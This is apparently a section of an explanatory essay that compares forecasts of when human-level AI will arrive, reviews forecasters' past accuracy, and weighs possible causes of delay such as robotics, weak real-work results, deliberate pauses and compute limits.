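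The average date of 2164 for a 90% chance of AGI comes from six of the eight answers, which ranged from 2075 to 2250. The other two people gave no date because they thought there was a 10–20% chance that a catastrophe would prevent AGI from ever arriving. So the chance that AGI won't arrive by 2100 partly reflects the risk of disaster, not only the possibility that AGI is extremely hard to build.

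| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | Not given | About 20% |
| Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 63% | 81% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | About 40%, by the calculation above | 80% |

The definitions differ, so small differences in the table mean little. Apart from Davidson's deliberately uninformed estimate, the estimated chances by 2100 are similar, while those by 2050 differ by a factor of three. Forecasters who disagree by decades about the most likely date can still agree that human-level AI will probably arrive this century. Individual members of a group disagree more. When Samotsvety (2022) asked eleven of its forecasters about AI that would transform society, their estimates of the chance by 2100 ranged from 45% to 99.5%, and the combined estimate was 81%.

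### Forecasts in late 2026

Some forecasts changed sharply after the spring survey. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also describe this as the ability to automate all white-collar work. They thought AI would probably reach an earlier milestone in 2027, at which an AI company would prefer having only AI researchers to having the world's best human researchers without AI.

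Their main evidence was a report by METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

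They then estimated in several ways when the AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in research ability gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI was doing gave late 2027, and extending staff members' own estimates of how much faster they worked gave mid-2028. The closeness of these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data comes from the same company over the same short period. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

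*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, an outside team that monitors global risks, also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should shorten but thought some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and wrote that it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

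As of February 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Its definition includes general robotic abilities, so it is stricter than definitions that cover only office work. But 80,000 Hours considers it too lax, because a system could meet it without being able to work independently for long or produce new scientific insights. In 2020, the typical Metaculus forecast put AGI 50 years away, but in the year before February 2026, the 25% and 50% dates both moved two years later.

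None of these groups represents experts in general. People who already expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI forecasting group or answer its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is broader, but it gave its answers before METR's report. A similar survey in December 2026 would probably produce earlier dates, though nobody can say how much earlier.

### How well have forecasters done?

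In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from as early as the 1950s. Over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The predictions looked much the same whether they came from experts or non-experts, and whether they had already failed or could still come true.

Forecasters in the 1960s and the 2000s expected to wait about the same number of years for human-level machine intelligence, although they had very different computers and theories. If their dates had followed from evidence, the wait should have changed. This suggests that many forecasters chose a date near enough to be interesting but too distant to embarrass them soon. That is a reason to distrust 2047, which was 24 years after the 2023 survey, but it doesn't support 2100, because people who predict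 a late date are not better informed just because others predicted early ones.

Shorter-term forecasts are a better test because we can check them. The 352 researchers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey gave dates for 32 specific milestones. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, reviewed these forecasts about seven years later and judged them "just right" overall. Researchers in 2022 did worse at forecasting one important skill. They did not expect AI to write simple Python programs until about 2027, but it could certainly do so by 2024.

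More recent forecasting errors have also mostly been underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a good rule was to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18. His own forecasts also underestimated progress, although critics had accused them of repeating company hype.

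In the spring 2026 survey, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The figure had risen from 1.5 hours to nearly the level forecast for December in less than three weeks.

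Optimistic forecasts have sometimes been wrong too. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. At 65%, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence, which they had placed in 2027, would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, a delay of only a year or two.

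Another group of forecasters, mostly early in their AI careers, had a median of 2030 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as the kind of people common in the AI safety community. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the group's combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. One year of success gives some reason to take their forecasts for the next few years seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about 2030, because a person can predict benchmark scores accurately and still be wrong about which scores amount to human-level ability.

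### Physical work

The most common reason for a later date is that robots lag behind programs that work with text and code. Even the best language model often fails when it controls a simulated robot. The AI Futures Project's headline forecast is about white-collar work, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes physical tasks, but Muehlhauser's test of human-level intelligence includes many manual jobs.

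If human-level intelligence only means matching people at cognitive tasks, clumsy robots need not delay it. They do matter under Muehlhauser's definition, but for them to push the date past 2100, robotics would have to stay below the human level for another 74 years. AI that could do research could help improve robots for most of that time. It would still have to wait for experiments, factories and repairs, so physical work could easily add years or decades, but it is hard to see why it would add most of a century.

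### Weak results on real work

Models do better on tests than on the work those tests are supposed to represent. Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any of the tasks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

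This is a good objection to reading a date directly from benchmark scores. It also makes the earliest forecasts less convincing, since an AI researcher has to have new ideas and recognise which results matter. But we would not expect a technology that needs another 74 years to average 82% on professional research work now. Two Claude models also reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The remaining faults could be much harder to remove than the earlier ones, which would make the later dates in the spring survey more plausible than 2027 or 2028.

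### A deliberate slowdown

Governments or companies could decide to stop before reaching human level. More than half of the AI researchers in a 2026 survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If they persuade enough people, their own forecast will be wrong because people chose to pause development, rather than because of a technical obstacle.

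A ten-year pause would move an arrival in 2030 to about 2040, or somewhat earlier if research continued in the meantime. To delay it past 2100, a ban would have to last for generations and cover every country able to build such systems. If a ban had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting 74 years would be 0.98^74, or about 22%. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting that long would be about 2%. Some international agreements have lasted a long time, so a lasting ban is possible, and it may be the most plausible reason, other than a catastrophe, that human-level machine intelligence would still not exist in 2100.

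### Limits on computing power

Companies have made much of their recent progress by training models with rapidly growing amounts of computing power, but that growth cannot continue indefinitely because chips, electricity and money are limited. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in both computing power and research staff to slow, and therefore expect slower progress, leaving aside any help from AI. War could also cut the supply of chips. Samotsvety's forecasters thought AGI by 2030 was roughly 20% more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan, where manufacturers make most of the world's advanced chips.

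Even if growth in computing power slows, the total still rises each year, and researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. If human-level machine intelligence were seven years away at the pace of 2026, progress would have to fall to less than a tenth of that pace to delay it past 2100. That could happen if current methods stopped improving and nobody found better ones, but given the history of AI since 2012, it is risky to assume that the next method will be as slow as the last.

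*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* lists conditions that must all hold, such as running an AI worker for under $25 an hour and greatly expanding the production of chips and electricity, and multiplies their probabilities. Multiplying many probabilities can make almost any outcome look unlikely. Ten conditions with a 60% chance each have a joint probability of 0.6^10, or 0.6%, if they are independent, but as high as 60% if they all depend on the same underlying cause.

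One reader objected that the conditions in the 2043 forecast are correlated, because cheap AI workers would be extremely profitable and so give companies a strong reason to build more chip factories and power stations. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier conditions hold, and people find it difficult to make that adjustment in their heads. Even if the estimate were right, it would cover only the years up to 2043, leaving another 57 before 2100.
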